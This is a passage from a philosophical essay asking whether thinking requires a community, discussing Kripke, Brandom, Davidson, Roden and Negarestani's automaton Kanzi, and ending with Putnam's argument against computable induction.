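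This reply seems to me about as strong as any in this area. It means that the quus problem gives us no reason to think a crowd can follow a rule but a lone person cannot, though it does not establish that a lone person can.

Two Oxford philosophers, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, defended the idea that a person could follow a rule alone, but on different grounds. In a 1986 commentary on Wittgenstein, which Malcolm quotes at length in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules* (1989), they held that a rule is internally related to the acts that accord with it. Part of what makes a rule "add 2" is that 1002 comes after 1000. On their view, what the neighbours would write is irrelevant, and there is nothing "conceptually awry" about a rule that only one person follows.

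Malcolm argued that a rule determines nothing unless people agree on how to apply it. He thought that road signs at a busy London junction would stop being signs if drivers could not agree which way they pointed. He granted that this agreement stays in the background and that a driver does not consult other motorists before turning. He also thought that a person who was always alone could no more have a language than buy and sell.

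Baker and Hacker (1990) answered Malcolm in *Malcolm on Language and Rules*. They accepted that people need to agree in their judgements and definitions to share a language, but denied that anyone needs such agreement to have a language at all. Malcolm had said that their version made Wittgenstein less original, and they replied that it was less striking but true.

Malcolm's examples of road signs and sales favour his view a little, because both exist to connect people. But a walker who ties rags to branches to find her way back also uses signs, and they work if she reads them on the way home as she meant them on the way out. The dispute depends on whether adding is more like selling or more like marking a trail, and the remarks about agreement that Malcolm collects from Wittgenstein's notebooks do not settle that.

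### Brandom on communities that are wrong

Brandom accepts much of Kripke's argument. He agrees that no stretch of behaviour picks out a single rule. He also rejects the appeal to dispositions because, as Roden summarises him in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, a person can violate a norm but cannot act against her own dispositions. But he does not let the community's verdict settle what is correct. In *Making It Explicit* he complains that philosophers who do so treat the community as a very large person who can approve and disapprove. On his view, only the community's members assess anything, and all of them may be mistaken.

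Brandom therefore builds norms out of relations between an "I" and a "thou", without a "we" whose judgment is final. Two scorekeepers may disagree about what a speaker is committed to, as Ada and Ben could over the paint, and there is no official score to check theirs against. Both scorekeepers distinguish between what the speaker thinks follows from a claim and what really follows, but they draw the line in different places. For Brandom, objectivity consists in everyone having to draw that line somewhere.

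Kiryushchenko (2016) points out that Brandom still has to explain how everyone in a community could be wrong about what is correct. Brandom avoids Blackburn's complaint about the orchestra, because on his view a unanimous vote for 5 would not make 5 the answer. But the same view weakens his case for needing other people. If each scorekeeper distinguishes for herself between what seems right and what is right, perhaps a single scorekeeper could do so by assessing her own past claims. Brandom has to reply that nobody could have got the idea of this distinction without someone else's claims to compare with her own.

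### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher, defended a very similar view. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), which Roden summarises, he started from the idea that to believe something is to hold it true. He argued that a creature that holds something true must grasp that it might be mistaken, so it needs the concept of a belief. He thought that we could have that concept only by applying it to one another, which requires a language. We say that a dog knows its master is home. If its master is Mr Smith, the president of the bank, we can also ask whether the dog knows that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is. Davidson said we have no real idea how to settle such questions about an animal that does not speak.

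In later papers, including "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson added an argument from what he called triangulation. A child says "table" when there is a table in front of her. The table caused her to say it, but so did the light coming off it, the pattern on her retina and the firing of certain nerves. If we consider the child alone, he thought, nothing makes the table, rather than the retinal pattern, the thing she is talking about. Suppose a second person also responds to the table, and each notices the other's response. The two causal chains run through different eyes and nerves but both start at the table, so the word is about the table. The second person also makes error possible. If the two have usually responded alike and then respond differently, at least one of them may have got something wrong.

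Davidson's triangulation requires only two creatures and an object they both respond to. It does not require a community with common customs, and Davidson even denied that two speakers must use words in the same way to understand each other.

One objection is that a single creature may be connected to the table by more than one causal chain. It can see the table and bump into it, and those two chains also meet at the table and at no point nearer the creature. It can also walk round the table and look again. Davidson could answer that this helps an observer say what the creature is responding to, but does not give the creature itself any idea of an object. That is fair, but two fish that dart away from a pike and from each other's darting don't gain an idea of an object that way either. Davidson admitted that triangulation alone is not enough for thought and that language is also needed. His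 argument then depends heavily on language, and whether language must be social is the question we were trying to answer.

Davidson's point about error is stronger. An animal that expects berries and finds none can be disappointed without discovering that it believed something false. Other people are a very good source of the idea of a false belief, because they often tell us we are wrong, but I don't think Davidson showed that they are the only possible source.

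### Two castaways

Daniel Defoe's Robinson Crusoe, who grew up in York, keeps a calendar on his island by cutting notches in a post, and later finds that he has missed a day or two. He is clearly reasoning, and he can make a mistake even though nobody on the island can point it out. The developmental claim is consistent with this, since he learned to count among other people. The maintenance claim implies at most that his reasoning will get worse.

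If the constitutive claim means that a commitment exists only while somebody is attributing it, then Crusoe lost his commitments when he was shipwrecked, which is absurd. Brandom would do better to say that the practice Crusoe joined in England still fixes what "Friday" commits him to, and that anyone who landed on the island could hold him to it. Past company, or the possibility of future company, would then be enough for him to have commitments. Brandom would also have to accept that a mind formed among others could go on reasoning after it had lost them, and that this would apply to a machine that had outlived its makers.

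Davidson went further in making thought depend on the past. In a thought experiment from 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally assembles an exact physical double of Davidson, which walks home and greets his friends. Davidson concluded that the double means nothing by its words because, although it has all of his skills, it has none of his history. A supporter of the developmental claim could say that the double thinks, since it has what learning normally provides. A supporter of the constitutive claim who relies on past company has to agree with Davidson, at least until the double has spent some time with other people.

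The harder case is a Crusoe who has been alone since birth. Blackburn takes an example from Michael Dummett in which a Rubik's cube washes up on this Crusoe's island and he learns to solve it at will, perhaps only with the help of rough diagrams he has made. We would naturally say that he follows principles.

Kripke did not deny this. In his view, anyone who credits Crusoe with a rule is treating him as one of us and judging him by our standards, and the argument excludes only an individual "considered in isolation". Blackburn finds it hard to see what the phrase adds. I also have to use my own community's words and standards to judge that there is a tree on an uninhabited island, but the tree is there whether or not anyone judges so, and the same seems true of Crusoe's technique.

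Brandom's reply is more definite. As Roden explains, Brandom distinguishes original from derived intentionality, where intentionality is the property of being about something. We can usefully describe a frog as believing that there is a fly in front of it, or a robot as wanting to get out of a maze, but on his view their intentionality derives from us, the interpreters. Derived intentionality requires some interpreters who have the original kind, and Brandom thinks these are creatures that hold one another to norms. The solitary Crusoe, like the frog, would have only derived intentionality.

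But he does more than the frog. When the cube comes out wrong, he may have misread his diagram, or the diagram itself may be wrong. He can go back over his turns to find out which, and then correct his turns or the diagram. He can also notice that he solved the cube by luck after a wrong turn. So he has a use for the difference between following his rule and getting what he wants, which success and failure alone would not give him. A sceptic can still ask whether his diagram has a bent meaning but, as Blackburn argued, can ask the same about anyone's.

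This Crusoe has no one to whom he owes an explanation. He does not give reasons if that means giving them to somebody, but he seems to make a modest start at reasoning if it is enough to have reasons, look for better ones and drop the bad ones.

### A mind that checks itself

Perhaps a solitary mind could provide the criticism that other minds would otherwise give it. It might keep records of its reasoning and judge them later, or divide itself into parts that criticise one another.

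Wittgenstein compared private checking to buying several copies of the morning paper to confirm that its reports were true. The copies all come off one press, so they can't confirm one another. In his best-known example, a man writes a sign in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, with nothing to tell him whether it is the same sensation each time except that it seems to be. Blackburn notes that the man does nothing with the entries and, for all we hear, forgets them. Suppose he uses them to predict when the sensation will return and what brings it on. If he misclassifies some, his predictions fail and he has to look for the mistake. "System soon enforces recognition of fallibility", Blackburn writes. He could then hardly believe that whatever seems right to him is right.

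*The Epistemology of Self knowledge and the Presuppositions of Rule following* gives another reason to think that a lone person could check their own reasoning. If someone were repeatedly wrong about their own intentions, we would begin to doubt that they had intentions at all, rather than conclude that they were an intelligent agent with poor self-knowledge. If so, it makes little sense to begin an argument for the social account by supposing that a lone person might be wrong about all the rules they follow.

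It is less clear whether earlier and later stages of one mind recognise each other in Hegel's sense. I can condemn what I wrote last year, and last year I could resolve to accept my later judgement, but my earlier self cannot reply. The man who resolved to eat no meat and then ate ham also had a past self, but that did not help him, because his later self could always overrule it.

Brandom is not well placed to press this objection. One of his own models of how norms become definite is the common-law judge, who decides a case by saying what earlier decisions really committed the court to. Later judges will treat that judge's ruling in the same way, and the dead judges cannot answer back either. If a series of judges can hold one another to a norm across time, we need to know why a series of stages in one life cannot. The best answer is probably that the judges are different people, with different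 educations and interests, and that none of them can arrange what a successor will think, whereas my later self has inherited my memories and most of my prejudices. But this is a difference of degree, and a mind that changed a great deal over a long life might be less like its younger self than one English judge is like the next.

The question is sharper for a machine in which one part proposes proofs and another looks for errors in them. If the second part only runs a fixed test, it responds to errors without understanding them, like a more elaborate version of the sensor that flashes "red". If both parts are copies with the same flaws, their agreement is no more a check than a second copy of the morning paper is a check on the first. And if a central controller can rewrite any part that objects, it is like Hegel's master, because the objections bind it only as long as it allows them to.

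But suppose that each part makes its own claims, keeps its own score of what the others are committed to, accepts that they may be right when it is wrong, and cannot delete them. I can see nothing missing from Brandom's description of a community except separate bodies. Reichold (2014), in *What is it like to be a discursive being?*, argues that separate bodies matter because Brandom's talk of commitment and entitlement tacitly relies on agents who are distinct in space and time. She may be right about how we tell speakers apart, but distinct processes in one machine are also distinct in space and time, so her argument would need something more to exclude them.

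If the parts meet all these conditions, the machine houses a community and is not a solitary mind. Otherwise it only appears to house one and, according to the constitutive claim, does not reason. The claim holds in both cases, but it is a much weaker objection to a lone machine, because counting machines from the outside would not reveal which kind it was.

### Who recognised the first recogniser?

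Brandom says that two people acquire the authority together, so he does not have to name a first recogniser. But this does not explain what they had beforehand that could become that authority.

His simplest model, which Roden discusses, is a man who takes tickets at a door, letting in people who have them and stopping those who don't. He need not think about entitlement. Just by treating the two groups differently, he makes a ticket into something that entitles its holder to enter. Creatures without language could do something similar, so norms might begin with this kind of behavior.

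Anandi Hattiangadi, whose criticism Roden takes up, objects that this brings back the quus problem. Opening the door to a ticket-holder fits the rule that ticket-holders may enter, but it also fits the rule that they may enter if they were born within five miles of the door. It even fits the rule that nobody may enter, if the man has made a mistake. In another of her examples, Emma, who has no language yet, kicks John when he points at something and says "That's red". We can't tell which rule she is punishing him for breaking. We could settle it by supposing that Emma has a definite thought about what John did wrong, but then we would be assuming the kind of thought the story was meant to explain.

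The Hegelian reply is that statuses and attitudes developed together gradually. Moynihan mentions that Brandom likes to repeat Wittgenstein's remark, "Light dawns gradually over the whole". Just as there was no first speaker of French whose parents spoke only Latin, there need not have been a first recogniser. Half-formed attitudes conferred half-formed statuses, which made slightly better-formed attitudes possible.

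This removes the regress, but Hattiangadi's difficulty was about content, and it also applies to the half-formed attitudes. The blog post *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) suggests that parts of Brandom's later work on Hegel can be read as a response. On that reading, Emma's descendants look back and make her practice definite by finding a rule in it, as a judge finds one in old cases, so nothing about Emma at the time has to settle what she was objecting to. Roden would presumably answer that the descendants need fully formed thoughts to do this, and that these thoughts are still unexplained.

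Another defence gives up trying to build norms out of anything simpler. Brandom says in *Making It Explicit* that it is norms all the way down. In *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, Lauer (2009) thinks that the book can be read as neither circular nor reductive, though he has to correct Brandom's own account of what he is doing. If this works, the regress objection shows that Brandom has not explained where norms came from, but it does not show that norms could exist without other people. Similarly, we may know that money depends on people accepting it without knowing how the first coins came to be accepted.

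Gradualism may blur the sharp line that made the constitutive claim attractive, a drawback its defenders seldom mention. If creatures that half recognise each other can have half-formed norms, there is no obvious reason to deny some small share of normativity to the Crusoe with the cube, who corrects his own diagrams.

### Roden's strange successors

David Roden, a British philosopher, uses these difficulties to argue that we cannot know in advance whether the minds that succeed ours would be social. He set out his view in the book *Posthuman Life* (2014) and used it against Brandom in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*. He uses "posthumans" to mean nonhuman agents that descend from us through some technical process, which could include the development of AI.

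Roden opposes what he calls anthropologically bounded posthumanism. Its supporters argue roughly that every agent must meet certain conditions, and that human beings, who know they are agents, can work out these conditions by reflecting on their own agency. Posthumans would be agents, so they would meet the same conditions. If one of the conditions is membership of a community that gives and asks for reasons, we know before meeting any posthumans that they will be talkers of some kind, however odd their bodies. On the unbounded view, which Roden prefers, we could find this out only by making posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves.

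Roden's objection to Brandom builds on the ticket-taker. Since bare responses do not determine a norm, Brandom's supporters may say that a group's behaviour is norm-governed if we, or an ideal interpreter, would properly interpret it that way. But Brandom criticised the American philosopher Daniel Dennett for explaining minds by how an interpreter would describe them without explaining what an interpreter is, and this reply leaves the same gap in Brandom's own account. We know that we interpret one another, and we have a little empirical knowledge of how we do it. But we do not know what every possible interpreter would have to be like, so we cannot use interpretation to set the limits of possible minds. Roden thinks this is fatal to Negarestani's project as well.

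Roden suggests what might lie outside the limits by describing a "hyperplastic" agent, one that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure and remain an agent able to make more. Such an agent would have to predict the effects of tiny adjustments to itself. Roden argues that words like "belief" and "desire" would be too coarse to help with this, so the agent would not describe itself in those terms, and we could not successfully do so either.

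The argument works if Roden only wants to show that minds are not guaranteed to be social. It gives no positive reason to expect unsocial minds, and the hyperplastic agent is much less clear than the Crusoe with the cube. An agent that constantly alters itself might need a coarse description of its aims more than we do, to tell improvement from damage. If it had no use for such descriptions, it would also differ from the machine in the usual AI-risk arguments, which has a final goal and knows it well enough to protect it. Roden also needs to explain what makes such a thing an agent. He raises this question in *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018) and says that his position rules out a purely conceptual answer.

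Moynihan, defending Negarestani, replies to Roden by separating two senses of "possible". The first concerns what could exist or happen at some time, and the second concerns which claims are consistent with one another. Rules involve the second sense because they cover cases that never arise, and what a speaker ought to say does not depend on how often she says it. Moynihan grants that many intelligences besides the human one are probably possible in the first sense. But he argues that anyone who talks about them has to be able to tell consistent descriptions from inconsistent ones, and so already relies on norms of correct use. He concludes that these norms limit Roden's "Posthuman Possibility Space".

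The premise seems right, but the conclusion seems too strong. If I describe a volcano in English, I must follow the rules of English, but the volcano is not bound by them. Similarly, the norms that Moynihan points to bind Roden when he describes these creatures, but it takes a further argument to show that they bind the creatures too. Moynihan might reply that minds differ from volcanoes because calling something intelligent means saying that it gets things right, which it could not do if no standard applied to it. This is a reasonable point about the word "intelligent", but Roden could give up the word and still ask what such creatures might do.

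Even if every mind must be subject to standards of correctness, it does not follow that other minds must hold it to those standards. Moynihan gives no separate argument for that step in his reply to Roden. He would have to use one from Brandom or Davidson, and the example of the Crusoe with the cube is a problem for both.

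## Negarestani's model of a mind made among others

Brandom and Davidson try to show by analysis that thinking needs other minds. Negarestani works more like an engineer. In *Intelligence and Spirit* he imagines a simple automaton and asks what someone would have to add before it counted as thinking. He thinks the additions would have to include a community with a shared language.

### A recipe for a mind

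In his conversation with Negarestani, Robin Mackay, who edited the book, describes its method as a thought experiment in the style of Kant. Kant started from our orderly experience and asked what must be in place for us to have it. Negarestani starts from the abilities of an adult reasoner and asks what must be in place for a machine to have them. He adds Hegel's claims that a mind is what it does and that it belongs to a community rather than an individual.

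The claim that a mind is what it does is a version of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its function, whatever it is made of, just as a clock is a clock whether it runs on springs or a quartz crystal. Negarestani applies this view to machines in an essay for the journal e-flux. If thinking consists of certain capacities, and we can find out what conditions and mechanisms each of them depends on, we can ask whether something other than a human could have them.

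He does not expect this to be simple. He told Mackay that "mind" is like "hardness", which means different things to an engineer looking at a whole metal beam, at its crystals or at its nanometre-scale structure. He thinks no single specialised algorithm could form concepts, but that we could capture the activity computationally by using different models for different levels. *The philosophical disability of reason*, a critical essay in *Radical Philosophy*, takes him to hold that a suitable algorithm exists even for the way thoughts are about things. That seems a fair reading, provided it doesn't mean that one algorithm could do everything.

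Negarestani also rejects a looser functionalism that would let almost anything have a mind. Le quotes his complaint that, on this "flat picture", a rock or a piece of Swiss cheese might qualify. To exclude them, Negarestani looks for the kinds of organisation that anything must have in order to do what minds do. He counts community and language among these.

Negarestani calls the automaton a toy model. In the lecture *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, he explains that a toy model leaves out enough detail for theorists to tinker with its parts and notice their own assumptions. He wants a "big" toy model, which combines ideas from neuroscience, developmental psychology, linguistics, computer science and other fields, even when those ideas seem incompatible. He says people learn from such a model partly by playing with it and then breaking it.

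It is less clear what a toy model can prove. In the e-flux essay, Negarestani borrows Sellars's idea of a recipe, a set of steps that anyone who wants to make a certain product ought to follow in certain circumstances. Even an excellent recipe may not be the only way to make the product. If the automaton ends up thinking, the story makes it plausible that a machine could learn to think among others. To show that the automaton needed those others, Negarestani must also show that at some stage nothing else could have done what they did.

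### Sensing without concepts

At first the automaton has sensors, a memory and a few built-in preferences, such as for its own survival. Negarestani places it in a scene from the opening of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As Le retells it, something grey and fuzzy comes out from behind another fuzzy thing, approaches a black shape and makes a noise. We would say that a monkey has left a bush and walked up to a monolith, but the automaton has no concept of a monkey, a bush or itself.

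But its impressions have some order. It registers that one item is behind another and that something is moving. It retains earlier impressions well enough to anticipate what comes next and respond according to its preferences.

In his lecture, Negarestani uses Kant's account of how the mind puts experience together to explain what the automaton still lacks. The mind places its impressions in space and time, and it carries earlier impressions forward so that they form a stable image with later ones. It then treats several images as views of one object, which requires a concept, a rule for combining them. Negarestani compares this to building a Lego robot. The bricks correspond to the images and the robot's design to the concept, because the design determines which bricks belong and how they fit together. The automaton can follow the grey patch across the scene, but it cannot yet judge that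 the patch is one animal seen from several sides.

Other minds have contributed nothing so far. Negarestani allows a lone machine to have perception, memory and anticipation, which would be enough for it to get out of the way of a falling rock.

One might object that "behind" and "next" are our words, not the automaton's. Negarestani admits that we describe its awareness by analogy with our own. He thinks this circularity is harmless, because the automaton already responds to an order in its surroundings that concepts later make explicit. He may be right, but he is assuming that the automaton's early states have the right structure to develop into thoughts.

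### Sue and Matata

Negarestani next gives the automaton a device for making sounds and a name, Kanzi, after a real bonobo that learned to use an artificial language. Moynihan recalls that the bonobo once signed for a stick and a marshmallow near a fire and then made himself a dessert. The automaton also gets two companions, Sue and Matata, two automata that can already think. It then goes through an upbringing, an idea Moynihan traces to Alan Turing, who suggested that engineers might build a child machine and educate it.

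Suppose Sue makes a certain sound whenever the grey item goes behind the black one. Seeing this always puts Kanzi in the same state, and Kanzi attaches the sound to that state. Negarestani says that Kanzi now has a labelled "meta-awareness", meaning an awareness of one of its own awarenesses under a name. Kanzi could already see the grey item go behind the black one, but now it can also register that it is seeing this.

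Sue and Matata supply a public label. They use it too, and can object if Kanzi uses it at the wrong time. But Kanzi could have attached its own mark to the state and checked its marks by using them to predict what the monkey would do, as Blackburn suggested for the man with the diary. Negarestani assumes that private labels would not be enough, and the story of Kanzi gives no new reason to believe that.

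Hearing a sound is also different from taking it as a report. A dog learns that the rattle of its lead comes before a walk, but it does not take the rattle as a statement about walks. Le explains that Kanzi must understand the role Sue's sounds play in presenting the world before it can hear them as anything more than noise. Kanzi was supposed to get much of this understanding from its education, so it is odd if the education cannot begin without that understanding. Because Sue and Matata can already think, their presence helps explain how a newcomer joins a community of thinkers but not how the first such community arose.

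### How things seem and how they are

Suppose the monkey goes behind the monolith and disappears from Kanzi's view. Sue, on the other side, makes the sound for a grey item beside a black one. Kanzi's impression and Sue's report conflict. Kanzi can reconcile them by supposing that there is a single scene, with the monkey still in it, and that the monkey only appears to be gone when seen from Kanzi's position. It can then work out what it would see from Sue's position.

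Negarestani thinks Kanzi learns from conflicts like this that things may not be as they seem. It comes to think of itself as having one point of view among several. Sue and Matata also make it aware of things its built-in preferences gave it no interest in.

In a passage that Le quotes, Negarestani makes the stronger claim that Kanzi *must* model its private awareness on a public language to distinguish before from after and fit both into one world. The obvious objection is that Kanzi could walk round the monolith and look. Negarestani could answer that a walk takes time. If Kanzi finds the monkey on the far side a minute later, it may conclude that the monkey went away and came back. But Sue's report conflicts with Kanzi's impression at the same moment, so Kanzi cannot explain the conflict by a change in the world.

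This is a good reason to value company, but Kanzi could also get two views at once from a second camera on a long stalk. Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019), a mostly admiring review, contrasts the book with predictive processing, a theory on which the brain predicts its sensory input and adjusts its model of the world to reduce prediction errors. The reviewer finds the theory convincing about perception and notes its experimental support, but sees gaps in how both it and the book explain reasoning. A predictive system working alone might well discover that the monolith was hiding the monkey, because that hypothesis would best predict what it saw as it moved.

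Negarestani could say that two camera images only differ, whereas Kanzi and Sue disagree. For Sue to correct Kanzi, Kanzi must take her sound as a claim that may be true, rather than as a reading from a distant sensor. This is a real difference, but the story does not explain how Kanzi moves from treating Sue as a sensor to treating her as a speaker. The Triple Ampersand review of the book ends with several open questions, including how exactly normative judgements emerge. Any answer would have to come at this stage of the story.

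### From signals to symbols

So far, each of Kanzi's labels matches one kind of situation. Negarestani, following Sellars, calls this matching "picturing". Some monkeys similarly have different alarm calls for different predators, but a monkey cannot combine its leopard call with others to report that the leopard was by the river yesterday.

To do that, Kanzi needs symbols it can combine. Negarestani imagines a group of automata whose continuous noises gradually settle into a small stock of distinct sounds as they interact. These sounds do not stand for anything by themselves, but they are useful because the automata can combine them in many ways. With twenty sounds, a creature has only twenty messages if it uses one sound for each, but 8,000 if it uses strings of three. Kanzi can now say that the grey item *was* there and *is now next to* the monolith.

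The other automata give Kanzi a reason to settle on the same sounds as everyone else, because a distinction that only Kanzi can hear is no use to Sue. This is a plausible account of how a system of speech sounds could develop without a designer. But Negarestani presents it as conceivable, and it does not show that combining symbols requires other speakers. Every digital computer stores information in discrete units that engineers have chosen, and a solitary machine could use such a code to keep notes. The Effective Altruism Forum overview, *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, points out that for Negarestani language is a medium of storage and thinking as well as communication. A solitary thinker could still use symbols to store information and to think.

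### Contesting what follows

In the last stage of its education, Kanzi learns to draw inferences. Negarestani relies here on Brandom's account of meaning, so Kanzi has to keep track of what its claims imply and exclude, as Ada and Ben did with the paint.

In Le's example, Kanzi thinks a thing is red, and Sue says it is red mixed with blue. Kanzi accepts the correction, treats the thing as purple from then on, and draws different conclusions about it.

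Le describes this as a new rule, but the two speakers seem to share the rules for colour words and disagree about which word applies. They would be disagreeing about a rule if Sue held that purple things count as red and Kanzi held that they do not. Looking harder at the thing would not settle that disagreement. They would have to give reasons for where they draw the line, perhaps that painters who mix red with blue need a separate word for the result.

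In this second case, Sue contributes a rival way of using the word and purposes that Kanzi may not share. A lone thinker could invent two ways of classifying colours and compare them, but could judge them only by its own purposes. So other speakers give a reasoner more reasons to consider. Negarestani also adopts Brandom's much stronger claim that without others there would be no meaning at all, which Kanzi's story does not independently support.

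Negarestani gives a more relaxed formulation in a 2025 text quoted in *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude*. He defines rationality there as a set of practices that force revision to meet resistance. The examples include counter-argument and replication. Counter-arguments usually come from other people, but an experimenter working alone can discover that a result does not replicate.

At the end of its education, Kanzi toasts a marshmallow over a fire it has made itself. Negarestani writes that the "it" that thinks has become "the I, or we, that thinks". Moynihan takes the book to indicate that human-level intelligence will *likely* arise again only in a system of several agents, and the story can't support a much stronger claim. Negarestani's functionalism makes it hard for him to argue that several agents are necessary. If a mind is what it does, Sue and Matata should matter only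 for what they do, and anything that did the same would serve as well, including other parts of the same machine.

### Meaning from moves and counter-moves

The Triple Ampersand review describes the book's account of interaction and meaning as its most novel contribution. In the standard picture of computation, which goes back to Turing, a machine takes an input, works on it without interruption and delivers an output, as when it multiplies two numbers. In interactive computation, a machine exchanges messages with its surroundings as it works, and what it receives later may depend on what it sent earlier. For example, when a program haggles over a price, its next offer depends on how the seller responded to the last one. Negarestani thinks that language is interactive computation.

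Negarestani describes such exchanges using ludics, a theory that the French logician Jean-Yves Girard developed around 2000. Girard began with plans for an exchange, which he called designs, rather than with rules of inference and what they can prove, as logicians often do. A design specifies which move to make and how to respond to each possible counter-move. When two designs play against each other, either the exchange ends because one side gives up, or it never properly finishes. The meaning of a sentence depends on which designs can be used to defend it and which can be used to challenge it.

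A basket of fruit illustrates the idea without Girard's notation. Kanzi says, "Every fruit in this basket is ripe." Matata may now choose any fruit, and she picks a plum. Kanzi replies that the plum is soft. Matata cuts it open and shows that it is soft because it is rotten, and Kanzi gives up. If Kanzi had said, "Some fruit in this basket is ripe," the choice would have been Kanzi's, and it could have picked a good pear. Neither "every" nor "some" refers to anything in the basket, but the rule about who may choose the fruit is enough to tell the two words apart.

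According to Non.copyriot's unsigned summary, *Review of Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, the book describes speech in terms of a speaker's competence, an interaction that tests it, and the impact of that interaction. In the example, Kanzi's competence is its ability to defend what it says, Matata tests it by choosing the plum, and the impact is that Kanzi withdraws its claim. The summary also attributes to Negarestani the conclusion that, for ludics, rules and the capacity to reason are inconceivable without interaction.

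This conclusion is plausible only if "interaction" keeps the sense it has in ludics, where designs interact. One logician can write both designs and run them on one laptop. Non.copyriot reports that the book describes a toy machine that produces meaning and contains two interacting agents. So reasoning might require moves and counter-moves without requiring two reasoners.

Losing an exchange also doesn't mean the player was wrong to make the claim. In the formal game, Kanzi stops because its plan contains no further answer. Negarestani needs Brandom's account of norms to say whether Kanzi *ought* to take back what it said about the fruit.

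The Triple Ampersand review criticizes the book for not properly addressing undecidability. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. A theory that ties meaning to how exchanges end faces a version of this limit, because participants may have no general way to tell a very long argument from an endless one. This need not refute the theory, since people understand each other without settling every argument, but anyone who treats language as computation should address it.

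### What an artificial mind should share with us

Negarestani thinks an artificial general intelligence should share the functions of human reason but need not share the structure humans happen to have. In the lecture, he contrasts this view with what he calls hard parochialism. Hard parochialists expect that combining enough abilities common in nature, such as solving problems or processing information, will produce general intelligence.

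He argues that this view rests on the same narrow picture of a human being as the sceptical view that a machine could never think because thought depends on human biology. Both, he says, see a human as an organism with a particular body and a particular kind of experience. The sceptics give these features so much weight that they rule out any thinking machine. The hard parochialists discard them and find little left that distinguishes a human reasoner from anything else that solves problems.

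Negarestani uses the term "soft parochialism" for modelling an artificial intelligence on the abilities of human reasoners, such as revising their own aims, weighing values and acting on what they know. He thinks this is necessary but not sufficient, because someone who copies our abilities may also copy accidental features of being human, which might come from our nervous systems, movement, grammar, scientific habits or economic arrangements. He therefore wants artificial intelligence research to be accompanied by a critical study of which features of human experience are accidental. When Mackay asked him about current research, Negarestani wondered why an artificial general intelligence would want to make coffee that tasted good to human beings.

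His most detailed example concerns time, which seems to us to flow from the past to the future. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann (1844–1906) explained statistically why things tend to become more disordered. There are far more disordered arrangements than orderly ones, so an orderly arrangement will probably give way to a disordered one. But by the same reasoning, things were probably more disordered in the past too, and they were not. The orderly past had seemed natural, but it needed an explanation. Negarestani takes this as a warning that we may mistake the direction of our own experience for a feature of the world.

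Yet he gives Kanzi a sense of before and after at the first stage. He can say that every agent needs some perspective on time, though not necessarily ours. Still, it is hard to separate functions from accidents when human beings are our only clear example of general intelligence.

The same problem affects Negarestani's claim about community. He lists deliberate interaction, meaning "negotiation, persuasion, or even threat and plotting", among the minimal abilities that an artificial general intelligence should share with us. A creature that had never had anyone to negotiate with would presumably lack this ability. So he partly assumes that general intelligence is social when he describes what he is trying to model. Roden might say that conversation is an accidental feature of human intelligence.

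Negarestani is aware of a similar problem. He told Mackay that if we recognise intelligence only by analogy with our own reasoning, we might be projecting our own image onto the universe, and that researchers in artificial general intelligence have not investigated this possibility enough. He also argues that people who ignore human reason to avoid this bias are especially likely to carry over human traits without noticing. That warning seems right, and it applies, for example, to anyone who imagines a machine with nothing human about it and then describes it as greedy.

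### The case against purely inductive minds

In an appendix to the book, Negarestani argues against the view that a mind needs no companions and only has to learn from data. Such a purely inductive mind would gain knowledge only by finding regularities in its past observations and using them to predict the future. Le names Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, as the appendix's targets, because he takes them to think of superintelligence as an ideal predictor that adjusts the probabilities of its hypotheses as evidence comes in.

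Negarestani sets out the argument more fully in *Three Nightmares of the Inductive Mind*, a 2017 essay in the journal Glass Bead. He begins with a general version of Hume's problem of induction. In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, but the conclusion adds nothing to the premises. Deduction therefore cannot take us from "All the emeralds observed so far are green" to the colour of the next emerald. An argument that predicts the next emerald's colour goes beyond its premises, so their truth no longer guarantees its conclusion. Concluding only that the next emerald is *probably* green does not avoid the problem, because past frequencies are a guide to the future only if the future resembles the past.

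Negarestani separates three difficulties that he thinks Hume treated as one. One concerns memory. A mind that learns from the past has to trust its records of it, but as Bertrand Russell pointed out, the world might have begun five minutes ago with all our memories in place.

Goodman raised another difficulty, which is how to choose the regularities to project into the future. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before the year 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore seems to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after 2100 will be green and the prediction that they will be blue, and a learner cannot tell from the data alone which word to use.

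The remaining difficulty is mathematical, and it comes from Hilary Putnam (1926–2016), an American philosopher. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the proof. Consider a method that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and, at each step, gives probabilities for the next digit. We would like it to satisfy two conditions:

- A computer can carry it out.
- On any sequence that a computer could generate, its predictions eventually converge on the correct digits.

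No method satisfies both. For any computable method, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next digit that the method gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method's predictions never converge on the right digits.

A simple example is a rule that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If *m* of the first *n* digits are ones, the rule assigns a probability of (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to the next digit being a one. When this probability is exactly one half, we can choose either digit, and here we choose 1.

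| Digits so far | Probability that the rule gives to 1 | Digit we choose |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sequence alternates forever, and the rule never detects the pattern, though a child soon would. A better method would detect it too, but the same procedure would then generate another sequence on which that method fails.

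In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a family of predictors that some computer scientists regard as a solution to the problem of induction. One of them averages the predictions of every computable hypothesis and in theory learns every computable pattern, but no computer can run it. Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's other approach does not avoid Putnam's argument either. Admirers often say that these methods justify preferring simple hypotheses. Negarestani replies that simplicity is a useful rule of thumb, but that a false theory may be simpler than the true one.

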